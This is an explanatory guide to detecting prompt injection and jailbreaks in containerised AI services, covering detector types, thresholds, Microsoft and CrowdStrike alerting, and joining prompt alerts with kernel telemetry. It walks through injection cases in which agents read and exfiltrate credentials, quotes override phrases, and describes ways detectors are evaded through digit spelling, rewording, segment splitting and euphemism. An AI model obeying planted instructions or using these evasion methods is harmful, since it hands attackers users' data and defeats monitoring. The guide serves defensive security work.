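# Alerting on dangerous prompts at runtime: combining prompt detection with container security telemetry

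## What are prompt alerts and container telemetry, and why combine them?

A prompt alert is a notice to a security team that text going into or coming out of a language model looked dangerous. Container telemetry is a record of the processes that software starts on the machine where it runs, the files it opens, the network connections it makes and the permissions it uses. Security teams have collected this telemetry for years, mostly to catch intruders in ordinary software. Prompt alerts came with language models, and they matter most where a model can do more than answer questions, because a dangerous prompt can then lead to a command running on a server. A joined alert links a suspicious prompt to the container events that seem to have resulted from it.

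### The parts of a deployed AI service

When a customer messages a support assistant on a shop's website, an application puts together a prompt, sends it to a language model and acts on the reply. The prompt is all the text the model receives for one response: the customer's message, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, such as to discuss only orders and returns) and anything the application has fetched to help, such as a page of the returns policy. The model may run in the shop's own cluster of machines or at an outside provider. If it runs at a provider, every prompt leaves the cluster over the network.

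The application runs in a container, which is an isolated group of processes. Unlike a virtual machine, a container shares the host's operating system kernel with the other containers on that host. Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across a cluster, places them in pods, each holding one or more containers. A pod has an identity in the cluster, called a ServiceAccount, and usually a token that proves it. Any program that can read the token can make requests to the cluster with that account's permissions.

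The arrangement is common. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, reports that 82% of container users run Kubernetes in production, up from 66% in 2023. It also reports that 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes for inference, which means running a trained model. The inference figure excludes companies that host no model and only call an outside provider's model from their own pods, which is how many support assistants work.

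The assistant becomes an agent once it has tools, for example to look up an order in a database, fetch a web page or run short scripts in a shell. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a goal, picks a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. Each result becomes part of the next prompt, so many people can get text to the model. A log line, a support ticket or a tool description may end up in the prompt, and the agent acts on it with its own credentials.

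### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is combined with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. *Falcon AIDR Detects Threats at the Prompt Layer in Kubernetes AI Applications*, a product announcement from the security company CrowdStrike, gives a typical example in which the user asks for a summary of a document, then tells the model to ignore previous instructions and include any sensitive configuration data. In an indirect injection, the attacker never talks to the model but plants text where the model will read it, and NIST notes that the victim is often the user. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system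 to approve it for interview.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks, and a single message can be both a jailbreak and an injection. But a jailbreaker usually wants the forbidden answer itself, while someone who plants instructions for a support assistant is more likely to want the data and permissions the assistant has.

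Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and nothing in the text reliably marks which part to obey. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that filters, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to separate instructions from data in a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a confusable deputy, a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. If that is right, some injections will get through any filter, and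 defenders need to know what the model did afterward.

### From text to commands

An attack on the support assistant might begin when a customer sends a link to a product page and asks whether the product works with one they already own. The assistant fetches the page, which contains instructions in text that no human visitor would notice, and the model follows them. The agent then starts a process in its container that reads a credential file and connects to a host the service has never contacted before.

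Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, staged a very similar scenario. They asked a coding agent to download and build a software project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server because the page presented the command as a necessary build step.

Commercial products have had the same weakness. In June 2025 a security researcher reported a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the researcher's own write-up, describes how instructions in a source file or web page could make the agent stop asking the user to confirm each command, and then run commands on the developer's machine. The researcher demonstrated this on a workstation, not in a pod. Microsoft fixed the flaw that August. In the same month CISA, the American cyber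 security agency, assessed the flaw for the public vulnerability record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). It rated the technical impact "total" and listed exploitation as "none", meaning that no known attacker had used the flaw.

A case from February 2026 did involve an intruder. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, had set up an AI agent with a shell to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on its GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that a crafted report title could therefore run commands on the machine that did the sorting, and that an attacker could work from there towards the company's publishing credentials. Cline concluded that giving a shell to a model that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline fixed it on 9 February, within half an hour of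 the researcher going public, but failed to revoke one exposed token. Eight days later, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software, which stayed current for about eight hours and installed an extra program, harmless in itself, on users' machines. Cline does not explain how the intruder obtained the token, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor "reportedly" got it through the prompt injection.

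### Counting what a detector gets right

A prompt detector is a rule, a classifier or a second model that scores text for injection, jailbreak or some other risk. A score above a chosen threshold produces a prompt alert. Detectors flag some harmless text and miss some risky text, and ten invented lines from the support assistant's traffic show how to count both kinds of mistake.

| Line | Text that reached the assistant | Attack? | Alert? |
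|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks when an order will arrive | No | No |
| 2 | A web page hides an order to read a credential file | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A customer wants to reset a password | No | No |
| 4 | A user orders the assistant to reveal its system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | A student asks what "ignore previous instructions" means | No | Yes |
| 6 | A customer queries an invoice | No | No |
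| 7 | An attachment hides an order spelt with digits for letters | Yes | No |
| 8 | A customer writes "disregard my last message, I found the receipt" | No | Yes |
| 9 | A customer asks for a refund in Portuguese | No | No |
| 10 | A user asks the assistant to play a character without rules and explain how to forge a receipt | Yes | Yes |

Four of the lines are attacks and the detector flagged three of them, so its true-positive rate is 75%. Six are harmless and it flagged two of them, so its false-positive rate is about 33%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real attacks. Three of the five alerts did, so precision is 60%.

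Precision affects how much of an analyst's time goes to false alarms, and it depends on the traffic as well as the detector. If there had been sixty harmless lines instead of six, the same false-positive rate would have produced twenty false alarms alongside the three real alerts, and precision would have fallen to 13%.

### What container telemetry records

To open a file or use the network, a program has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. On Linux, *openat2* opens a file, *connect* opens a network connection and *execve* starts a new program. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug in a login module. That one-sentence instruction leads to a long run of system calls as the agent reads source files, starts a compiler and runs the tests. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar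 and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on the need for these calls. However an attacker words an injected instruction, a process still has to make a system call to read a file on the host.

Security tools commonly watch system calls through eBPF, a Linux mechanism for loading small programs into the kernel and running them whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks each program for safety before accepting it. For example, a program could record every process in the support assistant's pod that opens a credential file. The application needs no changes, and a hijacked agent has little chance of switching the program off because the agent runs outside the kernel. Falco and Tetragon are open-source tools that use eBPF this way.

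Kubernetes also keeps an audit log of the requests that people and programs make to the cluster. Together, the two sources might show that a shell started in the assistant's pod, opened a token file and contacted an unfamiliar address, and that the pod's ServiceAccount then requested a list of the cluster's secrets. They cover less of what happens elsewhere. Some of an agent's tools run as processes in the pod, but others are remote services, and the pod's kernel can show little more than the connection to them.

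### The gap between the text and the process

In the attack on the support assistant, a prompt detector would raise an alert about strange instructions in a web page, but the alert wouldn't show whether the model followed them. A container tool would record a file read and an outbound connection, but not the reason for either. Harmless activity can produce similar records. Customers paste phishing emails into support chats to ask whether they are genuine, and the text looks like an attack. Applications read their own credential files whenever they log in to a database, and an assistant that fetches web pages contacts unfamiliar hosts all day.

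Zheng and colleagues call this a semantic gap between what an agent is trying to do and the low-level actions that result. In their example, a coding agent finds a malicious prompt while searching for documentation and plants a backdoor in the program it was asked to clean up. A monitor inside the application might log a successful tool call to execute a script, while a system-level monitor would log a shell writing to a file. Both entries would be accurate and look normal.

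Reading the records together narrows the possible explanations. If a web page contains an instruction to read a credential file, and a process started by the agent reads that file moments later, coincidence is unlikely. The strength of that inference depends on how the software matches prompts to processes, since a busy pod produces many events every second.

An organisation can match prompt alerts with container telemetry in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects the records from all its security tools so that they can be searched together. An analyst could search for everything that happened in the assistant's pod in the minute after a prompt alert. CrowdStrike sells a version of this. According to its announcement, a sensor for Kubernetes workloads captures the application's calls to the model, and the resulting prompt detections go to CrowdStrike's SIEM,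 where customers can correlate them with container telemetry and records of user identities and other machines. The announcement includes no figures on attacks caught or false alarms avoided.

Some attacks appear in only one of the two sources. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text may not start a process or open a file, so the prompt alert may be the only evidence. An intruder who exploits an ordinary web server bug leaves container events that no prompt caused. A team that looked only at alerts joining the two sources would miss both attacks.

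## How does a prompt alert differ from a guardrail and from jailbreak detection?

Jailbreak detection, guardrails and prompt alerts often depend on the same classifier, so people tend to confuse them. Jailbreak detection is a judgment about text. A guardrail allows, changes or blocks the request. A prompt alert is a record for somebody to investigate. Suppose a user tells the shop's support assistant to play a character without rules and explain how to forge a receipt. A detector can give the message a high score, a guardrail can keep it from the model, and an alert can show the security team who sent it. But a service can also score the message without acting on it, or block it without alerting anyone.

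| | Jailbreak detection | Guardrail | Prompt alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge whether text is a jailbreak | Stop or change a dangerous prompt or response | Start an investigation |
| Timing | Before or after the model runs | In the request path, while the user waits | Usually afterwards |
| Usual owner | Whoever supplies the classifier | The team that runs the application | The security team |
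| Cost of a false positive | None until something acts on the score | A customer gets no answer | An analyst loses time |
| Cost of a miss | Passes to whatever relies on the score | The attack reaches the model | Nobody investigates |

In the ten invented lines of traffic from the previous section, the detector flagged three attacks and two harmless messages. If the shop blocked everything flagged, it would stop the three attacks but also refuse to answer a student and a customer who had found a receipt. If it only raised alerts, the student and the customer would get their answers, and an analyst would spend a few minutes on each. But the model would also receive all three attacks, including the instruction in the web page to read a credential file. The attachment with the instruction spelt in digits would reach the model either way, because the detector didn't flag it.

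A guardrail also delays the user, since the application can't pass the prompt on until it has a verdict. CrowdStrike reports a detection time of 100 milliseconds or less in its internal tests. An alert can take longer without the user noticing, which leaves time to collect more evidence, such as an unusual volume of requests or the processes that started after the prompt. But an agent with shell access may run a command long before anyone reads the alert.

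### How Microsoft turns a verdict into an alert

Microsoft splits the work between two products on its Azure cloud. Prompt Shields, part of Azure AI Content Safety, classifies the text, and Defender for Cloud, a security monitoring service, produces the alerts. *Protecting Azure AI Workloads using Threat Protection for AI*, by a Microsoft employee (singhabhi, 2025), explains that when Prompt Shields detects a jailbreak attempt, it either filters the prompt or annotates it, which means attaching the verdict to the result. Defender then makes the verdict available to the security team. Defender is outside the request path, so turning it on shouldn't slow or break the application.

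Microsoft lets customers choose, for each kind of risk, whether a guardrail blocks or annotates what it detects. A shop worried about refusing real customers could annotate jailbreaks and have its security team follow up.

According to singhabhi, an alert contains the prompt, the IP address, details of the user and the resource the attacker targeted. Including the prompt text is optional. Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes a setting that adds suspicious segments of the prompt or the model's response to the alert, to help analysts judge what the user intended. With the setting off, an analyst would know the classifier had flagged something but would have to find the text elsewhere.

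### What Microsoft's alerts cover

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* is a catalogue of what Defender can report. Each entry has a severity and one or more tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as stealing credentials or avoiding defences. These are some of the entries that bear on the support assistant:

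| What Defender reports | Severity | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak attempt that Prompt Shields blocked | Medium | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion |
| A jailbreak attempt that Prompt Shields detected but didn't block | Medium | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion |
| Credentials in a model's response | Medium | Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration |
| Instructions in invisible characters | High | Impact |
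| A request from a suspicious client program | Medium | Execution, Reconnaissance, Initial Access |
| A connection through Tor, a network that hides IP addresses | High | Execution |
| An application calling a tool in an unexpected way | Low | Execution |

Analysts need to handle the two jailbreak entries differently. If the attempt was blocked, there is no model answer to check, so the analyst can concentrate on who made the attempt and whether they tried again. If Prompt Shields detected the attempt without blocking it, the analyst also needs to see how the model replied and what the agent did. Microsoft says an attempt may go unblocked because of the customer's filter settings or because confidence in the verdict was low. If the settings were the reason, the model may have received an obvious attack, whereas low confidence makes a false alarm more likely.

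Microsoft uses the word "jailbreak" broadly. It describes both alerts as covering attempts to manipulate the system prompt by direct injection, perhaps to reach sensitive data or privileged functions. Someone who tells the support assistant to reveal its system prompt could therefore trigger a jailbreak alert without wanting any forbidden content.

The credentials alert comes from the model's response, so it can reveal an attack whose prompt looked harmless, but it doesn't prove that there was an attack. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a guide to the catalogue, explains that a model may repeat passwords or keys from its training data, or that a prompt may lead the system to fetch them from the host's tools or memory. If the support assistant had read a token file, the second explanation would apply, and the container's record of opened files could help confirm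 it.

Microsoft uses the name ASCII smuggling for attacks that hide instructions in characters a model can read but a screen doesn't display. Microsoft usually associates the technique with indirect injection, and anas_hadidi gives three possible sources: a malicious user, an innocent user who pasted text without noticing the hidden instructions, or a connected document source. The guide rates this alert Medium, while the catalogue rates it High. The guide also lists the same tactics for this alert as for the preceding entry, on suspicious clients, which may be a copying mistake.

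A suspicious client is one whose user agent, the label a program sends to identify itself, matches a list kept by Microsoft's threat researchers. According to the catalogue, a match means that the customer's resources were "likely compromised", but according to the guide, it doesn't necessarily mean a breach. The guide's reading seems better unless there is other evidence, because a program can send any label.

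An alert's severity and tactic labels are a poor guide to what happened. Both jailbreak alerts are Medium, so a queue sorted by severity ranks an attack that Prompt Shields blocked the same as one that reached the model. A connection through Tor ranks above a model that printed a password. A blocked jailbreak is labeled Privilege Escalation even though nobody gained any privileges. The tactic labels mostly help a team file AI alerts alongside its other alerts.

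The catalogue has no entry for an indirect injection written in ordinary, visible characters, such as the instruction on the web page for the support assistant to read a credential file. If the assistant followed that instruction, the closest match would probably be the alert for unexpected tool use, which Microsoft rates Low.

Microsoft keeps changing the list. In March 2026 it added a preview alert for malicious content in uploaded AI models, and in May it withdrew one for unusual mentions of sensitive data. The catalogue also has preview alerts for agents built on Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI applications, including one for a phishing link in a tool's output. But Microsoft moved a range of agent features out of Defender for Cloud on 1 July 2026, as Miller (2026) reports in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365*. Customers now have to license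 Agent 365, a separate service, to get comparable protection for their agents.

### When the filter is off or the alert doesn't arrive

Defender's prompt alerts depend on what Prompt Shields detects. While the AI alerts were in preview, Microsoft's *Overview* of the service stated that alerts triggered by prompts rely on the Azure OpenAI content filter, and that opting out "can affect" Defender's ability to monitor and detect such attacks. Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI workloads (preview)* advised customers not to opt out. The service has since left preview, and Microsoft still describes it as working with Prompt Shields. The service scans only text, so it doesn't examine instructions in images or audio.

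A team that finds the filter too strict would do better to set it to annotate than to switch it off, because annotating lets prompts through but keeps the verdicts that the alerts need. Some alerts should still work without the filter because they rely on other evidence. For instance, Defender recognises Tor connections by IP address and checks the volume of requests for "wallet attacks", which run up a customer's bill.

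Defender may not raise an alert even when the filter is on. In *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts*, a question posted on Microsoft's support forum in March, Bansal (2026) described turning on the protection plan, following the set-up instructions, and sending known jailbreak prompts to a model in the UAE North region. Prompt Shields blocked the prompts, but Defender had raised no AI alerts after several days of tests.

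A Microsoft moderator replied the next day and suggested general checks, such as whether the right plan was on and whether a display filter was hiding the alerts. The moderator added that Defender may not always create an alert for activity that another service has blocked, but this seems to conflict with the catalogue, which has an entry for that case. According to an AI-generated answer on the same page, no documented setting, delay or regional limit would explain the missing alerts, and the answer suggested contacting Azure support. Bansal accepted neither answer, and the cause remains unknown.

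One user's report doesn't show how common the problem is. The connection works in at least some cases. In a test on jeffreyappel.nl, a practitioner's blog, a single blocked jailbreak produced both an alert and an incident for analysts to open. A team can test its own set-up in the same way, and Microsoft has published a workshop in which participants deliberately trigger jailbreak, phishing-link and suspicious-client alerts. Running such a test after every change to the filter would catch the failure that Bansal described, which is otherwise easy to miss because the alert list is also empty when there are no attacks.

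### Report, transform and block at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's product for this work is AI Detection and Response (AIDR), which CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents at runtime* presents under the newer name Falcon Guardian. It receives text from collectors, the components that capture prompts and responses. A collector can be a browser extension, a gateway between applications and models, or a few lines of code in the application. CrowdStrike's *AIDR Overview* defines three actions that a customer can assign to a detector:

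- Report records the detection and leaves the text alone.
- Transform changes the detected text before returning it to the collector, for example by hiding all but the last four digits of a phone number.
- Block flags the request as blocked, but "the collector decides how to enforce the block".

The transform action suits personal data, because a sentence usually still makes sense after a phone number is removed. An injected instruction is harder to remove from a prompt safely, and CrowdStrike's *Prompt Rules* lists only the report and block actions for malicious prompts.

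To decide whether to block a prompt, the application sends it to AIDR and waits while the detectors run. In an example from CrowdStrike's *Application Collectors*, a user tells a hospital chatbot to forget the medical privacy rules and show psychiatric records. AIDR's reply sets the "blocked" field to true and gives the reason as prompt injection, with a confidence of 1.0. The application then chooses whether to cancel the request, inform the user or carry on.

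That last step is easy to leave out. If the support assistant's developers sent every prompt to AIDR but never read the "blocked" field, the model would receive all the attacks, and CrowdStrike's log would still list them as blocked. To tell whether a prompt was actually stopped, an analyst needs to know which collector sent the event. Gateway and agent collectors enforce the flag automatically. The gateway Bifrost, for example, responds to the flag with a code indicating that a guardrail intervened. Browser collectors automatically enforce the flag on what the user sends but not on the model's replies. Logging collectors handle events separately from the live request, so they can't stop anything.

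The Kubernetes collector appears to be mainly a source of alerts. In its announcement of the collector, CrowdStrike described detecting prompt attacks but mentioned blocking only for actions that might follow, such as an attempt to escape the container.

Customers can also suspend enforcement on purpose. In CrowdStrike's Report Only Mode, AIDR evaluates the rules and logs the results but sends no verdict back, so the request proceeds. The console relabels Block as Alert. CrowdStrike's documentation is inconsistent about the log status of these events, which is "reported" in *Inspection Rules* and "alerted" in *Next-Gen SIEM*. Anyone counting the requests that a policy would have blocked should search for both.

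### When to alert without blocking

The case for alerting alone is clearest when a detector is new, because nobody yet knows how often it will flag the shop's ordinary customers. The shop can measure this from a week of alerts without turning anyone away. CrowdStrike recommends starting with monitoring and report actions, then blocking the risks that the monitoring finds.

Alerting also suits evidence that is too weak to justify a refusal. CrowdStrike's *Access Rules* gives the example of a company chatbot that answers personnel questions. One rule reports any use of the chatbot by a contractor, and another reports any answer that contains personal details. Both events can be legitimate, so neither rule blocks the answer. A third rule blocks it when both of the others match, because a contractor is then about to receive someone's personal details.

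Blocking becomes more important as the model is able to do more. If the support assistant can only answer questions about orders, a missed jailbreak may produce an embarrassing reply, which an analyst can deal with the next morning. If the assistant has a shell and can read credential files, an attacker may steal the credentials in seconds. An alert helps the team revoke them and trace the attacker, but preventing the theft requires a block or tighter limits on the agent's tools and permissions.

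### What is lost by blocking without alerting

If a guardrail blocks prompts without alerting anyone, an attacker can keep rewording a message until one gets through. The detector's results won't show the attack it missed, so the blocked attempts may be the only warning. Microsoft has a preview alert for prompts that probe an application for its instructions or limits, and notes that such prompts may come before an injection or a jailbreak.

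The security team also needs to know who is behind the attempts. Requests to the model come from the support assistant's pod, so their IP address may reveal nothing about the customer. Microsoft lets developers attach details of the user and the application to each request, and Defender copies those details into the alert. An analyst can then identify the user, trace the original IP address and see whether the same person has targeted other applications. The security team can't get this information from a refusal message on the customer's screen.

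Silent blocking also hides the guardrail's mistakes. The customer who wrote "disregard my last message, I found the receipt" would get a refusal and probably leave, and the shop would have no reason to adjust the threshold.

Blocking a request can make the record of it less complete. CrowdStrike warns that a blocking action may stop the remaining detectors from running. In the hospital example, the prompt injection detector blocked the request before the check for known malicious addresses could run. If the prompt had contained a link to an attacker's server, the finding might not have included it. Access rules can also leave gaps in the record, because a rule set to "Ignore and Stop" lets a request through without logging it. A team that wants to exempt a noisy application but keep the log entries can choose "Allow and Stop" instead.

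A missing alert does more harm when the injection is indirect, because the person whose request fails is often not the attacker. Suppose someone hides instructions in a product review that the support assistant reads. The guardrail blocks the prompt, and a customer with an ordinary question gets an error. Unless somebody investigates, the review stays up, and the next customer who asks about that product gets the same error.

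## How does a detector decide that a prompt is dangerous?

The simplest prompt detectors look for suspicious phrases. Detectors that use more computation also examine the user's request, the model's reply or the model's internal calculations. Any of them can work as intended and still miss an attack if its developers built it to look for something else.

### What the detector looks for

"Injection", "jailbreak", "harmful topic" and "secret in the text" are different targets, and a detector for one may ignore the others. Four invented examples from the support assistant show the difference:

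| Text | Injection | Jailbreak | Harmful topic | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page hides an order to read a credential file | Yes | No | No | No |
| A user asks outright how to forge a receipt | No | No | Yes | No |
| A user asks the assistant to play a character without rules and explain how to forge a receipt | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| The assistant's reply contains a database password | No | No | No | Yes |

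If the shop had only a harmful-topic detector, the web page would probably raise no alert, because reading a file isn't a harmful topic. An injection detector would probably pass the plain question about receipts, because it isn't an attempt to take control of the model. Munirathinam (2026) notes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the AgentHarm benchmark measures whether agents complete harmful tasks, not whether an injection succeeds, and that this distinction matters when evaluating a detector.

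Detectors with similar labels can differ in scope. Anthropic trained the cyber security classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to distinguish four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as escaping from a container, low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. These classifiers don't cover fraud, web scraping or attempts to reveal the system prompt, although other classifiers cover some of what they leave out. In the ten invented lines of traffic, they would therefore not flag the user who demanded the system prompt, and probably not the one who wanted to forge a receipt.

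### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes a sequence of characters, usually in a notation called a regular expression. One rule might look for "ignore" or "disregard", then up to three other words, then "instructions". If the software finds that sequence, it outputs the name of the rule and often a severity. Matching takes little computing, and an analyst can see which words matched. Rules also work well for detecting secrets such as access keys, many of which have a fixed prefix and length.

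But a rule can't distinguish an order from a question about one. The rule above would flag the student who asks what "ignore previous instructions" means. It would miss the same order reworded as "pay no attention to what they told you earlier" or translated into Portuguese. It would also miss an order spelt with digits in place of letters, unless the software first converted the digits back.

Munirathinam wrote prompt-shield, an open-source detector, and tested it on 8,276 attack prompts that were not used to design it. With only the pattern rules switched on, it caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections, which contain no such words.

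Looser matching catches more reworded attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Munirathinam borrowed a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences and made it count synonyms as partial matches. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts with attack-like vocabulary, the false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. The method caught 19 of 20 test attacks in their original wording, but an attacker who knew which synonyms it recognised could reword all 20 to get past it.

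Some tools also compare a prompt's meaning with a store of known malicious prompts. That can catch a paraphrase, but not an attack unlike anything in the store.

### One page through a small classifier

Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, is a small language model fine-tuned to classify text as harmless or malicious. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its scores on labelled examples fit the labels. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 have 22 million and 86 million parameters, so both take far less computing power to run than a typical chat model.

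Suppose the support assistant fetches the product page that contains the hidden order to read a credential file. The classifier's software first splits the page into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. Suppose this page has 1,200 tokens.

The 1,200-token page is too long for the detector to process at once. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) followed Meta's guidance to split long inputs into 512-token segments. Split this way, the page becomes two segments of 512 tokens and one of 176, with the hidden instruction in the second.

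For each segment, the classifier produces two raw scores, called logits: *a* for attack and *b* for harmless. The softmax formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

p(attack) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here e is about 2.718. If the second segment has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, the calculation is 4.48 / (4.48 + 0.61), which gives 0.88. The logits in this table are all invented:

| Segment | Tokens | *a* (attack) | *b* (harmless) | Score |
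|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 512 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 176 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

The software then combines the three scores. Liu kept the highest, 0.88, which is above Prompt Guard 2's default threshold of 0.5, so the page raises an alert. The average would have been 0.31, too low to raise an alert, because the harmless text around the order brings it down.

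Keeping the highest segment score makes false alarms more likely on long documents, because every segment is another chance to cross the threshold. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of crossing it, a harmless document of twenty segments would raise an alert about 18% of the time.

Splitting can also divide an instruction into two pieces that look harmless. Overlapping segments reduce that risk, and Liu used them for another detector, Sheltron, following its documentation. Most of the other detectors in Liu's tests cut off whatever didn't fit. A detector that processed only the first 512 tokens of the product page would miss the hidden order.

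A small classifier can rely too heavily on vocabulary. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes "over-defence", in which a classifier flags a harmless prompt because it contains words such as "ignore" or "system". Unfamiliar formatting can also cause false alarms. When a banking tool in Liu's tests returned a short record with the message "Password updated.", the PIGuard detector scored it 1.00, although it contained no instruction. Liu concludes that detectors work best on text in the same form as their training examples.

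### Choosing the threshold

Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier research showing that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so fewer than 88% of pages that score 0.88 may be attacks. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant chosen using labelled examples. With a constant of 2, the second segment's score would fall from 0.88 to 0.73. The segments would stay in the same order, but a threshold of 0.8 would miss the attack.

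A team can set the threshold from its own traffic. It might score 1,000 harmless tool outputs and choose the value that only ten of them exceed, for a false-positive rate of about 1%. Liu set thresholds this way, but on the same harmless text used to evaluate the detectors, which makes the detectors look slightly better than they would in service. The threshold can greatly change how many injections a detector catches. On one set of tool outputs, PIGuard caught 73% of injections at its default threshold while flagging 20% of harmless outputs, but it caught only 2% of injections when the threshold was raised to cut false positives to 1%.

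One detector can have several thresholds. The shop might block anything above 0.95 and send an alert for scores between 0.5 and 0.95. It could also make the threshold depend on who sent the prompt. Prompt-shield tracks near misses from each source. In Munirathinam's test, the tool received ten suspicious prompts that fell just short of the threshold, then blocked another from the same source that would normally have passed. This could catch an attacker who keeps rewording a message, if the system can tell users apart.

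### Judges that know the user's task

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives a text and a question about it. Unlike a classifier that sees only the text, it can take the user's task into account. An email telling the assistant to cancel an order is suspicious if the customer asked about delivery times, but not if the customer asked to cancel it.

Liu gave a judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was the probability that the judge's first token would be "Yes", divided by the sum of the probabilities for "Yes" and "No". If those probabilities were 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the score would be 0.75.

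The two judges that Liu tried had 7 and 8 billion parameters and ran once for every tool output, which takes far more computation than running Prompt Guard 2. They read only the first 6,000 characters. Their results may depend heavily on the question they are asked. Liu asked about unwanted actions, and one judge caught 61% and 69% of two kinds of attack involving code, but only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant answered, for instance by reversing the text. Liu didn't test other wordings, so a better question might close some of that gap. An attacker can also write text aimed at the judge, which is itself a language model.

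For harmful topics, developers often fine-tune a language model as a dedicated judge, called a guard model, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. It reads a prompt, or a prompt with its reply, and outputs a single token such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to predict one token encourages it to rely on shortcuts. They showed guard models a prompt a little at a time and found that the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and that moving the phrase could reverse the verdict.

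Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely than Qwen3Guard's did, with an average gap of 0.0875 against 0.1384. But it has to reconstruct parts of the text under both labels to classify it.

A model can also assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, telling Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. The method suits alerting better than blocking,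 since the assessment comes after the reply and includes much of what an analyst would want to know.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which also makes mistakes. Self-assessment might also be less reliable for injections than for openly harmful requests from users, because an instruction that has misled the model could influence its assessment too.

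### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant. It turns the total, *z*, into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the softmax formula for two classes, where *z* = *a* − *b*.

Probes add very little computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion. Because a probe needs access to the activations, an organization that runs its own model could add one, but an organization that calls an outside provider's model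 would have to rely on the provider to add it.

A single odd token can produce a very high score, so in training Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals over 16 tokens. In an invented example, a token with a total of 8 would score above 0.99 on its own, but if the other fifteen each had a total of −2, the average would be −1.4 and the score about 0.2. In deployment, they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it takes less memory.

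Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score every token. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless question before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, because half the examples that start that way are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe can then give the opening a low score without a penalty, while a high score in a harmless conversation incurs a large one.

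The finished probe resisted recorded jailbreaks almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Some attacks look harmless when a detector reads the prompt and the reply separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attacker who scatters the words of a forbidden question across functions in code, then asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. Other attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the reply would look something like a recipe to a classifier that saw only the reply.

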